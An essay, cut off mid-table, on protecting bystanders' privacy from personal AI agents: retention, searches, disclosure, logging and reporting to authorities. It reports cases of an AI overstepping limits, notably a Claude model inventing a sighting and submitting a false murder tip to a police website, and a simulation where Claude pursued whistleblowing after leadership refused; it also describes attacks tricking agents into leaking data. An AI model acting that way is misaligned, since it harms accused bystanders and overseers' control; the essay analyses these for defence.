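Courts can suspend any deletion schedule. In May 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve every ChatGPT conversation until further notice, including those that users had deleted, as Harshika recounts on a software company's blog. The court lifted the duty for new conversations that autumn. Under an order that broad, the wearer with 300 bystanders a day would accumulate another 54,000 records in 180 days. An expiry rule can't prevent this, but if it was already in force, only two days of older records would exist when the order arrived.

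Most disputes call for much less. If the bookkeeper's accusation leads to a lawsuit, her message is evidence, and Ruth's employer must keep it. The lawsuit is then the recorded reason for an extension. The agent should preserve only what bears on the case, stored where the agent can't use it for other tasks. When the case ends, the agent should delete what it preserved, as the NSA must with material it keeps for lawsuits.

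Automatic expiry can also hurt a bystander. If a landlord threatens a tenant while wearing camera glasses, the tenant may want the recording as evidence, while the landlord benefits if it is deleted after two days. A bystander who knows about a recording should therefore be able to ask the provider to preserve it. The provider can keep the recording without releasing it until a court decides who may see it.

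### Summaries that keep the sensitive part

Suppose the agent deletes Tom's message, the summary and the embedding on time, but has already concluded that he is a poor choice for important clients. The conclusion doesn't mention the scan, so a search for health information won't find it. The conclusion will expire with the rest if the agent recorded where it came from. But if the agent stored it as a general fact about Ruth's team, it will remain after the message is deleted, and Tom will go on losing work.

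Inspecting the files can't rule this out, so providers should also test how the agent behaves. They could give one of two identical agents an invented message about a colleague's scan. After the deletion deadline, they would ask both agents who should take an important client on Thursday, who seems reliable, and whether anyone on the team has been ill. They would have to repeat the questions many times, because a model's answers vary by chance. If the two agents' answers differ more than chance can explain, the agent that received the message has kept something derived from it.

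## Controlling searches of what was kept

A two-day limit still leaves an agent with two days of notes about other people, anything it kept longer for a task, and often a mailbox that goes back years. The facts about any one person are scattered through this material and hard to put together without a search. Suppose Ruth's neighbour Paul emailed her in March that he had started working nights. In June he asked her to take in a parcel while he was in hospital, and in September the residents' association copied her into a message about his unpaid service charges. A search that brings up all three emails creates a file on Paul that nobody had before.

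A search can also reveal something that no single record contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and its booking code in another. In a third, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Yang and colleagues invented 288 cases like this. In each, they gave an agent an ordinary job that didn't require the secret and told it not to volunteer private facts the job didn't need. With six different memory systems, the agent still stated the complete secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. It did so in 22.9% of cases when the model received the whole history instead of a few retrieved notes.

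The system with the lowest leak rate did well mainly because it lost information. The facts that made up the secret reached the model in only 60% of its trials. When they did, the model revealed the secret 13.8% of the time, about as often as with the worst system. These figures come from one small model that completed few of its tasks, and the secrets belonged to the user rather than a bystander. They are still a reason not to rely on a model to withhold facts it has received.

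### Three kinds of search

In a named search, Ruth asks about a particular person, for example what Paul has said about the fence. In a task search, the agent looks things up on its own to complete a task she gave it. A scheduled search runs without a request at the time, for example when the agent goes through everything each morning to brief Ruth on the people she will meet.

Task searches are the easiest to overlook. Suppose Ruth asks who can cover the front desk on Thursday:

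1. The agent turns her question into a search phrase, such as "staff availability Thursday".
2. A program converts the phrase into an embedding, as it did with each stored note.
3. The program compares the embeddings and scores every note.
4. It picks the few notes with the highest scores (at most five in the test by Yang and colleagues).
5. It copies their text into the model's prompt, next to Ruth's question.
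6. The model writes an answer.

Tom's message about his scan on Thursday scores well, so the program picks it in the fourth step, even though nobody typed his name. From the fifth step on, the model has the information about the scan, and nothing outside the model prevents it from mentioning the hospital in its answer.

The score measures whether a note could help with the answer, not whether the agent may use it. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about what Monica chose at the market. The search returned a note about somebody else's market visit.

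### What should count as a query

The American surveillance law defined a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve stored communications, as DOJ OIG explains. That wording suits someone typing into a search box. It fits a task search badly, because the agent chooses the terms, and a scan of everything may not use any. A definition for agents could be:

*A query is any operation, started by a person or a program, that selects from material the agent can reach and uses the selection to answer, to act or to write a new record. It is a query about a particular person if it names them, singles them out, or narrows earlier results to them.*

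"Material the agent can reach" includes Ruth's mailbox. Otherwise the agent could delete its own note about Tom after two days and find the original email on the third day. Writing a new record counts because some agents merge their notes overnight, and a merged note can combine Paul's night shifts, hospital stay and debts before anyone asks about him. Building a search index, making backups and deleting expired notes don't count, as long as the agent does nothing else with the contents.

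The words about narrowing come from the FBI's participants filter, which let staff pick one person out of a list without the system treating it as a search. An agent could let Ruth do the same thing in many ways, such as by clicking on one face in a grid of photos, sorting messages by sender, or following a question about the whole team with "and which of those were Tom's?" Each of these should count as a new query about one person. The surveillance court may have reached a similar view. The American Prospect reports, based on talking points the administration sent to Congress, that the court's secret ruling of March 2026 requires agencies to re-engineer their filter tools to follow the query rules.

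Under this definition, an agent may run hundreds of queries a day, so only a few should need a person's decision.

### Leaving bystanders out by default

To exclude bystanders from a search, the agent has to label each record when it captures it. The label should name the people concerned and the setting, as well as the source, reason and expiry date that the retention rule already requires. Before scoring any records, the search program removes those about bystanders, except the ones the task needs. Removing them before scoring keeps them from taking one of the five places or reaching the model.

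When the FBI made its staff opt in to searching Section 702 data, it also added a reminder for those who hadn't opted in, so that they wouldn't leave the data out by mistake. Ruth's agent could do the same, but it should show the reminder after every search. If the reminder appeared only when the agent had held something back, she would know there was something to find.

The labels also let an agent keep separate stores for the office, the home and the school gate, and search one without opening the others. This can make the agent more useful as well as more discreet. Wang, Wang and colleagues reran 3,767 searches on two public collections of long personal histories, limiting each search to the right person's records. The share of the needed evidence that appeared among the first 20 results rose from 43% to 53%, and the program made 98% fewer comparisons. The gain depends on the evidence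 always being in the store that is searched, as it was in these collections. In practice, a search of the office store for why Ruth can't work on Thursday could miss a dentist's appointment in her home calendar.

The same study also tested whether a program could judge which notes a search may use from their text alone, without labels. In 72 cases, neither of two such checkers caught any violations when allowed to block at most 1% of the notes the task needed. Two trained annotators agreed almost perfectly on whose record a note was, but hardly at all on whether a policy prohibited its use. The second result is weak because few notes were prohibited. Still, the findings support deciding by where a note came from, as the retention rule does.

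Keeping data in separate stores doesn't by itself prevent disclosure. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) cites an attack that extracted private exchanges from two kinds of agent memory just by prompting the agent. *GateMem* (2026) tested agents whose memory is shared by several people, as colleagues in Ruth's office might share one. Agents that retrieved notes from a store still disclosed information to people not entitled to it, and some deleted information could reappear. Putting the whole history into the prompt gave the best balance of usefulness, access control and forgetting, but needed much more computation.

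Yang and colleagues found the most leaks when the model had the whole history, which seems to conflict with the result above. But the two tests measure different things. A model that sees everything may be better both at following a rule about who may know what and at combining facts that no rule covers. Combining facts is the more serious danger for bystanders, because they haven't set any rules.

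### Giving the model only what the task needs

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) presented an early design for limiting access, meant to stop outsiders from tricking an agent into revealing its user's data. An agent booking a restaurant table should give a phone number but not a medical history. In the paper's attack, the outsider misrepresents the situation, for example by claiming that invading aliens will attack the Earth unless the agent answers.

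Their design splits the work between two models. One sees the user's data and the task, and selects the data the task needs. It never sees the outsider's messages, so the outsider can't influence the selection. The other model talks to the outsider and has only the selected data. If the outsider asks for more data, the agent has to ask the user.

They tested the design on invented profiles with details such as age, medication and religion, in tasks such as booking a doctor's appointment:

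| Model | Private details withheld under attack: ordinary agent | With AirGapAgent | Needed details given without an attack: ordinary agent | With AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45% | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini Pro | 38% | 92% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 87% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 35% | 91% | 87% | 83% |

On multiple-choice questions, the protection is large, and the task loses between almost none and about a tenth of the details it needed. On a harder set of questions, protection under attack with Gemini Ultra was 93% for multiple choice but only 84% when the model wrote its own answers, which is closer to what agents do. Gemini Ultra also labelled which details were appropriate, which favours it in the comparison. All four models are now old, but the design doesn't depend on them. A better model can still be tricked into revealing data, but only data it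 has received.

Later designs also limit how much of the selected notes the model sees. *DP-MemView* (2026) describes a design that stores memories with placeholders instead of private details, gives the model only the parts relevant to the task, and restores the details on the user's device afterwards. Ruth's model could then plan the rota from "[person 1] away Thursday", and her laptop would fill in Tom's name. A note such as "[person 1] away for [medical appointment]" would hide his name but still reveal the sensitive part, so the agent should leave out the reason for the absence.

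None of these tests included bystanders. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) comes closest to a usable model for a test that would, because its benchmark labels each task with the kind of information it requires and whether the user has consented. A version for bystanders would also have to mark whose information it is and treat the user as someone who might misuse it. AirGapAgent completely trusts the user's description of the task, which is reasonable when the data are the user's own. But when the data are about Paul, he may need protection from Ruth.

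### Stating a purpose

A model can only select data as precisely as its task is defined. A task such as "help with health" or "help at work" gives the model almost no basis for excluding anything. When Bagdasarian and colleagues replaced a specific task with its general area, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. For film recommendations, it fell from 95.7% to 50%.

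The FBI had a similar problem when it let staff choose a reason for a search from a menu. The surveillance court doubted that the menu reasons showed why each search was justified, and in 2021 the FBI replaced the menu with a box for writing out the facts. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies also tend to define their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". It proposes that the user's task should set the limit instead.

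Ruth states the purpose of most searches when she asks her question. Before searching, the agent should record that purpose and the people, settings and period it covers, and it shouldn't widen these limits after seeing the results. If the request is too vague to set them, the agent asks one question. A scheduled search needs a purpose that Ruth approves when she sets it up. That approval should lapse, as the FBI's approvals do after 180 days. Otherwise, a briefing she wanted for one busy month will go on collecting facts about her visitors for years.

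### Searches that need more than a purpose

A search should need extra approval, even with a clear purpose, if it gathers material on one person from several settings or over a long period, covers many people at once, or looks for information about children or anyone's health. At the office, the approval should come from someone who doesn't benefit from the result, such as the data protection officer. At home there is usually no such person, so the agent should refuse the broad search and offer a narrower one.

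An agent can run an approved search more reliably than FBI staff can. In the year after the 2024 reforms, 68 of the FBI's searches for Americans failed the basic legal standard. Staff mistyped the search term in 37 of them, and in another 13 they left out a limit, usually one that a lawyer had approved as part of the search. An agent can run exactly the search that was approved, including its limits. It can also identify Tom by his address book entry instead of a typed name, though if the office has two Toms, it has to ask which one is meant.

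### Four requests

Ruth asks when Tom said he would finish the budget. This is a named search with an obvious purpose, so the agent needs no further reason. It looks in the office store for what Tom has written about the budget and gives her the date. If he wrote that he would finish on Wednesday because of his scan the next day, the selecting model passes on "Wednesday" and leaves out the scan.

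Next she asks for a menu for Saturday's dinner and names her four guests. She doesn't mention allergies, but the agent has to search for them, and it finds her earlier instruction to remember that Nora is allergic to nuts. If the agent excluded all health information about other people, it could suggest a dish that puts Nora in hospital. Planning a meal should therefore always allow the agent to retrieve the guests' food allergies, but nothing else about their health. The search should also leave out Nora's divorce, which is irrelevant to the menu.

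She then asks for everything Paul has ever said to her. She has named a person but no task, so the agent asks what she needs it for. If she is in a dispute with him about the fence, it collects what he wrote about the fence. If she says she is just curious, it declines to put a file together, though she can still read the emails in her mailbox.

In the last request, another user wants to know where his ex-partner has been on weekday evenings. His agent might be able to work it out from friends' messages, photographs and an old shared calendar. It should refuse to reconstruct her movements whatever reason he gives. If he says he needs to know when she is collecting their daughter, the agent can look up the time they agreed.

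The refusal is harder to defend when the user needs evidence for the police that her ex-partner is following her. Her agent should be able to list the times he turned up at her home or workplace, with any pictures it has lawfully kept. It should use only encounters where she was present, and leave out what friends have said about where he goes. A stalker posing as a victim could ask for the same list. He would get only occasions he already knew about, which reveal much less than a full record of her movements, but the list might still help him see a pattern in her week.

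### Users who approve everything

Asking Ruth for permission more often would not strengthen these rules. Kochar and colleagues argue that companies have turned consent into a routine click that overrides the legal duty to minimise data. Some products are moving away from asking. When Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products, they found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier approves actions instead of the user. The user sees fewer prompts but also has fewer chances to notice a search that goes too far.

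Prompts are worth keeping for the few unusual searches that Ruth could reasonably either approve or refuse. They protect her from her agent's mistakes, but the agent also has to protect Paul from Ruth by refusing some searches she would gladly approve.

### Purposes that are easily invented

Anyone can make up a reason for a search. Bagdasarian and colleagues used Gemini to write the false circumstances for their attacks, and the ordinary agents revealed more than half of the private details. A rule that only checks whether a reason sounds convincing will fail, especially if the agent writes the reason itself.

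A stated purpose works better as a limit on what the search returns. If Ruth pretends to be planning a dinner, she gets only a list of food allergies. She can still split a forbidden search into permitted pieces, asking about Paul's parcel one day, his working hours the next and his service charges the day after. The agent should count the queries about one person over several weeks and treat a series that adds up to a profile as a single broad search. Any threshold will sometimes be wrong. Ruth may ask about Tom twenty times in a month because they are finishing a project together, so the agent should also consider how many different parts of his life the questions cover.

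### An agent that judges its user

The rules here depend on the form of the search, not on the user's motives. Many users will rightly object to their own agent deciding whether they are jealous or vindictive. To judge this, the agent would have to build a profile of the user, and its judgement would often be unfair. A jealous husband and somebody planning a surprise party therefore get the same answer when they ask for one person's movements over several weeks, and this will annoy the party planner.

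Refusals can also discourage people from making searches they ought to make. The FBI has developed a tool that scores a proposed search as low, medium or high risk, and one witness told the inspector general that staff might respond to a high score by abandoning a proper search instead of correcting it. Whenever an agent refuses a search, it should therefore name the narrower search it would run. If someone's safety is under urgent threat, the agent should run that narrower search immediately, with a check afterwards.

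The rules also can't stop Ruth from searching her mailbox by hand, as she could before she had an agent. It might take her an evening to find Paul's emails, and she would probably miss any that concern him but don't name him.

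## Deciding what the agent may pass on or act upon

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to move Thursday's client meeting because Tom, who looks after that client, will be away. The agent writes to the client, asks a booking service's agent for another room, and changes the shared calendar. It could mention Tom's scan in any of these places. Other people could also hear an answer meant only for Ruth if the glasses read it aloud in a full lift. Tom sent his message in confidence, so the agent may tell the client that the meeting has to move, but not why.

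### How often models say too much

Researchers usually test for this by giving a model private facts and a job, then checking what it writes. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 improperly revealed private information 39% of the time in ConfAIde, a test from 2023. PrivacyLens (2024) expanded short descriptions of sensitive situations into records of an agent at work, to study a model's actions as well as its answers. AgentDAM (2025) tested agents doing multi-step tasks on websites and also found leaks. These tests typically involved very little information, sometimes a single secret, whereas Ruth's mailbox holds thousands of facts about other people.

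Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people with about 147 facts each, about subjects such as money, health, housing and relationships. They gave a model all the facts about one person and asked it to write messages on that person's behalf, for example to a landlord about a lease. Each person had about 46 such tasks. An average task needed about seven of the facts, while about 84 clearly didn't belong in the message. The researchers had GPT-5 judge which facts belonged in each message while playing three characters with different attitudes to privacy, and they counted only the facts on which all three agreed.

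Each model wrote every message five times, and the main score is the share of facts that it disclosed at least once where they didn't belong. A score of 69% therefore doesn't mean that 69% of the messages contained a leak. A second score is the average share of needed facts that the messages included.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
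| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

One message gave a company's benefits coordinator the file number of a divorce case, and another told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. Models often picked the right subject but said too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, but also leaked 14% of those it didn't need. An agent makes the same mistake if it mentions Tom's relevant absence and then adds the reason for it.

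Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that models leak less mainly by saying less. That was true of GPT-4o, but GPT-5 included almost as many needed facts as Qwen-3 and leaked about a third as many unneeded ones, so a model can leak less without leaving out much that is needed. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it also decided which facts belonged. The scores may also be too low for every model, because the program that checked the messages counted a fact only if it was stated completely and explicitly, and so might not have counted "Tom away Thursday (hospital)" as a leak.

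The person exposed in this test is the user. Some of the invented facts, such as a spouse's infidelity, also concern other people, but the test doesn't score the harm to them. Ruth has less reason to check a draft for Tom's secrets than for her own.

### Newer models and office work

The models in the table are more than a year old, but newer ones still make these mistakes. *AgentCIScope* (2026) demonstrates one such mistake by GPT-6 Astra, which is among the strongest models now on sale. A human resources employee asks the agent to send an update about a job candidate, using information from Gmail and Google Docs, and the agent discloses more than it should. The case is similar to Tom's because files like these are mostly about people other than the user. A single demonstration doesn't establish an error rate, though.

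*CI-Work* (2026) has more cases, with 125 workplace tasks covering five directions in which information moves within a company or out of it. Each task normally includes four facts the agent should pass on and four it should keep back. Models that conveyed more of the needed facts also tended to leak more, but the correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in leakage, which leaves a lot of room for better design. Models were also more careful in some directions than in others, so they seem to respond roughly to rank and to whether someone is an outsider.

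*PiSAs* (2026) tests systems of agents that serve several users at once. OpenAI's models had the lowest overall violation rates and the Kimi models consistently had the highest. The agents leaked far more in a task about a thesis than in one about a permit. A provider that tests its agent only on tasks where leaks are less common will therefore underestimate how often the agent leaks information.

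Nearly all this evidence is about text. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) lists a benchmark for phone agents that process images, but having your details appear on a phone screen is different from being a stranger in a picture, like the courier outside the clinic. To test the courier's case, researchers would have to give an agent pictures that include strangers, ask about something else in each picture, and count how often its answers mention the strangers.

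### Fifty messages

Even an agent with a low error rate is likely to leak something about Tom over many messages. If each message independently has a 2% chance of leaking something about him, the chance that fifty messages are all clean is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 64%. For *n* messages with a leak rate of *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

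| Leak rate per message | After 50 messages | After 500 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 0.2% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

An agent that sends 20 messages each working day sends 5,000 in about a year. A filter that stops nine leaks in ten would move it from the first row to the second, so the risk of a leak would reach 5% after about 500 messages instead of 50. To keep that risk at 5% for a whole year, the agent could leak information in only one message in 100,000.

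Real leaks aren't fully independent. GPT-5 leaked 9.6% of the facts when it wrote the messages for 40 tasks once each, and 25.1% at least once when it wrote them five times. If every fact had the same independent chance of leaking in each round, the second figure would have been about 40%. Some facts probably leak repeatedly and others hardly ever. Most bystanders would then be safer than the table suggests, but a few would be much worse off, because an agent that has once treated Tom's scan as relevant may well do so again.

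The best way to lower the risk is to send the model fewer facts about bystanders. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this by keeping the needed facts constant and adding facts that didn't belong. GPT-5's leaks rose steadily, and its messages included no more of the needed facts.

### What instructions, training and filters change

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this on GPT-5 with several instructions, the strictest of which allowed only facts without which the purpose would be impossible to achieve. Under that instruction, the model leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. An instruction that stressed completing the task had the opposite effect. The strict instruction may still be worth using to protect bystanders, because the client can ask for missing details but Ruth can't take back a sentence about Tom's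 scan.

A version of Qwen-3 30B that reasons before writing leaked less than the version that doesn't, while still including about as many needed facts. Larger models in the same family also did better, but only up to a point.

Training can do more to prevent leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, on a small Qwen model. After 48 tasks from CIMemories, the original model had leaked about 26% of the facts, a version trained with an older method about 21%, and the self-distilled version less than 5%. These figures probably aren't directly comparable with those in the first table, where a much larger Qwen model leaked 69%, because the test conditions seem to have differed. The comparison among the three versions still holds because they all took the same test.

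Other training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be helpful can unintentionally make it volunteer private facts where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Providers should repeat their disclosure tests after every update to the model.

Filters catch some of what the model misses, but the two tend to miss the same kinds of information. In *AgentCIScope*, agents were much better at holding back a credit card number than details that are private only in some settings, such as what a person likes. Filters that look for regular patterns have the same weakness, so Tom's scan could get past both the model and the filter.

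A monitor can work earlier, before the model writes anything. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes one that predicts from what a search has retrieved whether the answer will break the rules, and it catches most violations. A monitor can also catch most violations if it raises the alarm too often, so a provider has to measure false alarms too. The study also found that agents with a memory break the rules more often than agents without one, and that the gap grows with use.

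### "A colleague"

American intelligence agencies replace Americans' names in their reports with general terms, and AI agents can do the same. The agent should write "a colleague" or "a neighbour" in anything it sends, unless the recipient needs the name to do what the message asks. A hotel needs its guest's name and an ambulance crew treating Nora may need hers, but the client doesn't need Tom's.

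The agent should first remove every fact the message doesn't need, and only then consider names. In Tom's case, masking the name isn't enough, because the client deals with nobody else at the office and will know who "a colleague" is. The agent can instead write "We need to move Thursday's meeting", which doesn't mention anyone.

The bookkeeper's case is more dangerous. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to query the contractor's bills. If it writes that "an employee" has reported invoices for repairs nobody carried out, the contractor will guess who it was, because the office is small. The bookkeeper, or a colleague he wrongly suspects, could lose their job. The agent should ask for the job sheets for all repairs since January, without hinting that anyone has reported a problem.

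A program outside the model can do part of this work by taking the names from the labels on the stored notes and replacing them in each message before it leaves. The program will do this every time, whereas a model follows an instruction only most of the time. But the program will miss a phrase like "the one who does the budget", which also identifies Tom. When a sentence concerns health or a similar matter, the agent should show Ruth that sentence alone before sending it to anyone who wasn't part of the original conversation. If it shows her the whole email, she is likely to skim it and approve it.

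The same limits should apply to actions. The agent can use Tom's absence to move the meeting, but it shouldn't use his scan as a reason to give the client to somebody else.

### Other agents and tools

Ruth can read an email before it goes out, but she sees much less when her agent passes work to other agents. Kochar and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to book a trip. That agent hands the job to a travel company's agent, which passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent and enters them in a booking system. Three parties now have the user's details, and the user typically knows about only the first agent.

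If the trip is for Tom, he may not know even that one. Suppose he needs a ground-floor room because of an operation. The hotel needs to know about the room, but neither it nor the travel company needs to know about the operation. Ruth's agent has to leave the operation out of the first handover, because afterwards it can't control what the others repeat.

Filtering is harder when agents talk to each other. *Loose Lips* (2026) introduces a benchmark for dialogues in which one agent holds private information and gradually exposes it while working on a task with another. An agent might tell the hotel's agent that Tom can't manage stairs, then ask for a late breakfast because of his medication, then ask about the nearest hospital. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they reveal more about his health. The filter therefore has to check each new message together with everything the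 other agent has already received.

The agent could send Tom's details with a label reading "for this booking only", but the label would need legal backing, at least a contract that forbids the recipient to keep the details or pass them on for any other purpose. Kochar and colleagues recount that Do Not Track, a browser setting for asking websites not to track the user, failed because it depended on companies regulating themselves. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, is doing better because California law backs it and attorneys general in three states have enforced it.

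Providers can already check the data that passes through the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, using control points called interceptors to inspect, filter or change it. Of the 22 companies in the audit by Kochar and colleagues, 16 use this protocol in their own products. Only five use the main protocol for communication between agents, so providers can still build similar checks into that protocol before it becomes widely used.

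### A false tip to the police

An agent can do a bystander the most harm by reporting them to the authorities. On 18 July 2026, someone using a Philadelphia police website appeared to offer help with an unsolved murder. The writer said "I may have information regarding this case", said they had seen a person who matched the description near the street concerned, and asked the police to get in touch.

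Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote the tip and invented the sighting. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The company had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description for anyone to match. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

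The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police, who say they first heard of it on 7 October, called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others in which the company's models did things they shouldn't have on real websites, and says that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

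The incident is weaker evidence against reporting than it first appears. The tip named nobody, and Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, so it hadn't weighed any evidence or decided to accuse anyone. An agent that had really seen a crime might do better.

The incident is good evidence about the conditions in which such an agent would work. The tip looked like a message from a member of the public, and the company that ran the model took more than two months to notice it. Officials haven't explained why the site treated the tip as spam, so it is unclear whether a more detailed false tip would have got through. If it had, the words "someone matching the description" might have strengthened suspicion of a real person, who could not have questioned the witness.

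Anthropic's instructions listed what the model must not do, but the list was incomplete. A provider should instead list the sites and forms an agent may submit to, and have software outside the model block the rest. Even complete instructions may fail on their own. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another test in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the reported cases in testing, and accepts that training isn't yet enough by itself.

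### The case for reporting

An agent may be the only one able to help. A child whose father wears the glasses can't easily report him. The bookkeeper risks her livelihood if she goes to the police, and Ruth may prefer not to make trouble with a contractor. Most people would think badly of a human secretary who found proof of a serious crime in the post and filed it without telling anyone. An agent that reads the same letter and says nothing puts the offender's privacy ahead of the victim's interests.

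Models have already shown some inclination to act in such cases. Reports of Claude contacting authorities in tests date back to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a later simulation in which Claude raised concerns with a company's leadership, which rejected them. Claude then helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, accepted that Claude's motives might have been ethical but called the incident "clearly an example of AI out of control".

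Lynch's objection is fair when applied to an agent that keeps looking for another route after the people in charge have refused. It would go too far if applied to the coaching itself. If the bookkeeper asks her own agent how to report fraud safely, it should tell her, because she decides whether to act, she knows the people involved, and the police can ask her follow-up questions.

An agent that reports by itself has none of those advantages, and because serious crimes are rare, most of its reports would probably be wrong. Suppose agents scan 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 contain evidence of a serious crime, and they recognise 99% of the real cases and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the innocent ones, which would be very good. They would report 990 real cases and about 100,000 innocent ones, so the police would have to find about one real case in every hundred reports, among the jokes,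 film plots and quarrels. These numbers are invented, but the result is similar for any rare crime unless false alarms are almost as rare as the crime.

People would also exploit such an agent. Anyone who wanted to get Paul into trouble could email Ruth an invented account of his crimes and let her agent forward it, making it look like independent evidence. And the bookkeeper wrote to Ruth in confidence. If Ruth's agent had sent the bookkeeper's message to the police, it would have exposed her as the source without asking her.

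### Crime and danger to life

Agents therefore shouldn't copy the intelligence agencies' exception for evidence of crime, which covers even a builder paid in cash. An agent should not report anyone to an authority on its own initiative. It should tell Ruth what the bookkeeper wrote, since the message was addressed to her. If Ruth wants to report the fraud, the agent can help her find the right office and draft a report for her to sign, and should remind her that the report could identify the bookkeeper. The police can still seek a warrant if they have grounds of their own.

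Under this rule, some users will read about a crime and do nothing, and some will have committed it themselves. The agent can refuse to help those users hide the crime, but some offences it could have reported will go unreported.

Danger to life needs a separate rule, because a mistaken call for help does much less harm to a bystander than a false accusation. If Ruth's glasses show a man collapsed on the pavement, the agent should tell her at once and offer to call an ambulance. If she doesn't answer, perhaps because she is hurt too, it should make the call. It should say that it is an AI system, describe what it saw or heard without guessing at the cause, and give the location. It needn't say who the man is unless the crew asks and the name would help to treat him. A mistaken call wastes the crew's time, which is serious when it happens often.

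A written threat of suicide is less clear. If Nora writes to Ruth that she can't go on living, the agent should show Ruth the message immediately rather than saving it for an evening summary, because Ruth knows whether Nora talks like this after every bad week. If Ruth doesn't respond, the agent can try someone else Ruth has chosen as an emergency contact. It should call the emergency services only if the message describes something already under way, such as an overdose.

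The hardest case is a wearer who is attacking someone. He won't approve a call for help, so a rule that requires his approval would let him block help for his victim. The agent should be able to call over his objection, provided that it hears or sees the danger directly and isn't inferring it from old messages. It could first ask aloud whether anyone needs help, which would let the victim answer and would clear up some false alarms from films and rough play. The question could also provoke the attacker, so a provider would need advice from people who work with victims of violence before choosing between a spoken question and a silent call. The provider should also test the function on recordings of ordinary noisy households, and leave it off if most of the calls would be mistakes.

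## Auditing the agent and answering bystanders

Limits on capturing, keeping, searching and sharing protect Tom only if somebody can find out when the agent breaks them. Ruth sees the agent's answers but not the steps behind them, and Tom sees neither. To check the agent, an auditor needs a log, an automatic record of what the agent did with other people's data.

### What the log records

Suppose the agent captures Tom's chat message on Monday and uses it on Tuesday to move Thursday's client meeting. The log would contain four entries:

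| Step | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Monday 11:04, record 812, office chat, one bystander | Fill in a form on the screen |
| Keep | Monday 11:05, record 813, a note made from 812, expires Friday | Plan Thursday's staffing |
| Search | Tuesday 9:30, five records selected, including 813 | Ruth asked who is free on Thursday |
| Share | Tuesday 9:41, message to a client, based on 813 | Ruth asked to move the meeting |

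An agent doesn't need a chat window to fill in a form, so the reason in the first entry shows a violation. The other three look proper, but the last doesn't show whether the agent told the client about the hospital, so the auditor has to read the message.

The program that guards the store, not the model, should write these entries and copy the reason from Ruth's request.

A complete log is harder to keep once agents hand work to each other. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses activity logs, real-time monitoring and identifiers that show which agent is involved. It notes that the company running an agent can generally see everything the agent produces, while an outside service sees only its own interactions with the agent. An agent can also start other agents, and in 2024 there was no reliable way to tell when it had done so. If one of these other agents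 reads Ruth's mail, her log has to include that too.

### A second store of data about bystanders

If the log contained names, anyone who stole it could see who writes to Ruth, how often, and when her agent looked them up. The entries should therefore contain record numbers and no text, names or subjects. The store keeps the list that links record 812 to Tom, and deletes that link when the record expires. Replacing Tom's name with a code calculated from it would protect him less, because anyone with the staff list could calculate the code for each name and see which one matched.

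The log has to be kept longer than the data, or nobody could check that the agent deleted anything. Ninety days seems enough for most entries, after which the provider needs only monthly totals. Entries about sharing should be kept longer, perhaps a year, and stay linked to the person, since Tom may want a recipient to delete what it received. These periods are judgements, because keeping entries longer helps auditors but also exposes more data if the log is stolen.

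Looking up Tom in the log should count as a query about him. Ruth's employer also shouldn't be able to browse the log, because a record of everything her agent did is close to a record of her working day.

### How many records to check

An auditor can't read every record, so she takes a random sample. If a share *p* of all events are violations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen events contain no violations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, she needs that chance to be 0.05 or less, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). When 1% of events are violations, this is 298.07, so she has to check 299 events.

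| Share of events that are violations | Events to check | Work at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
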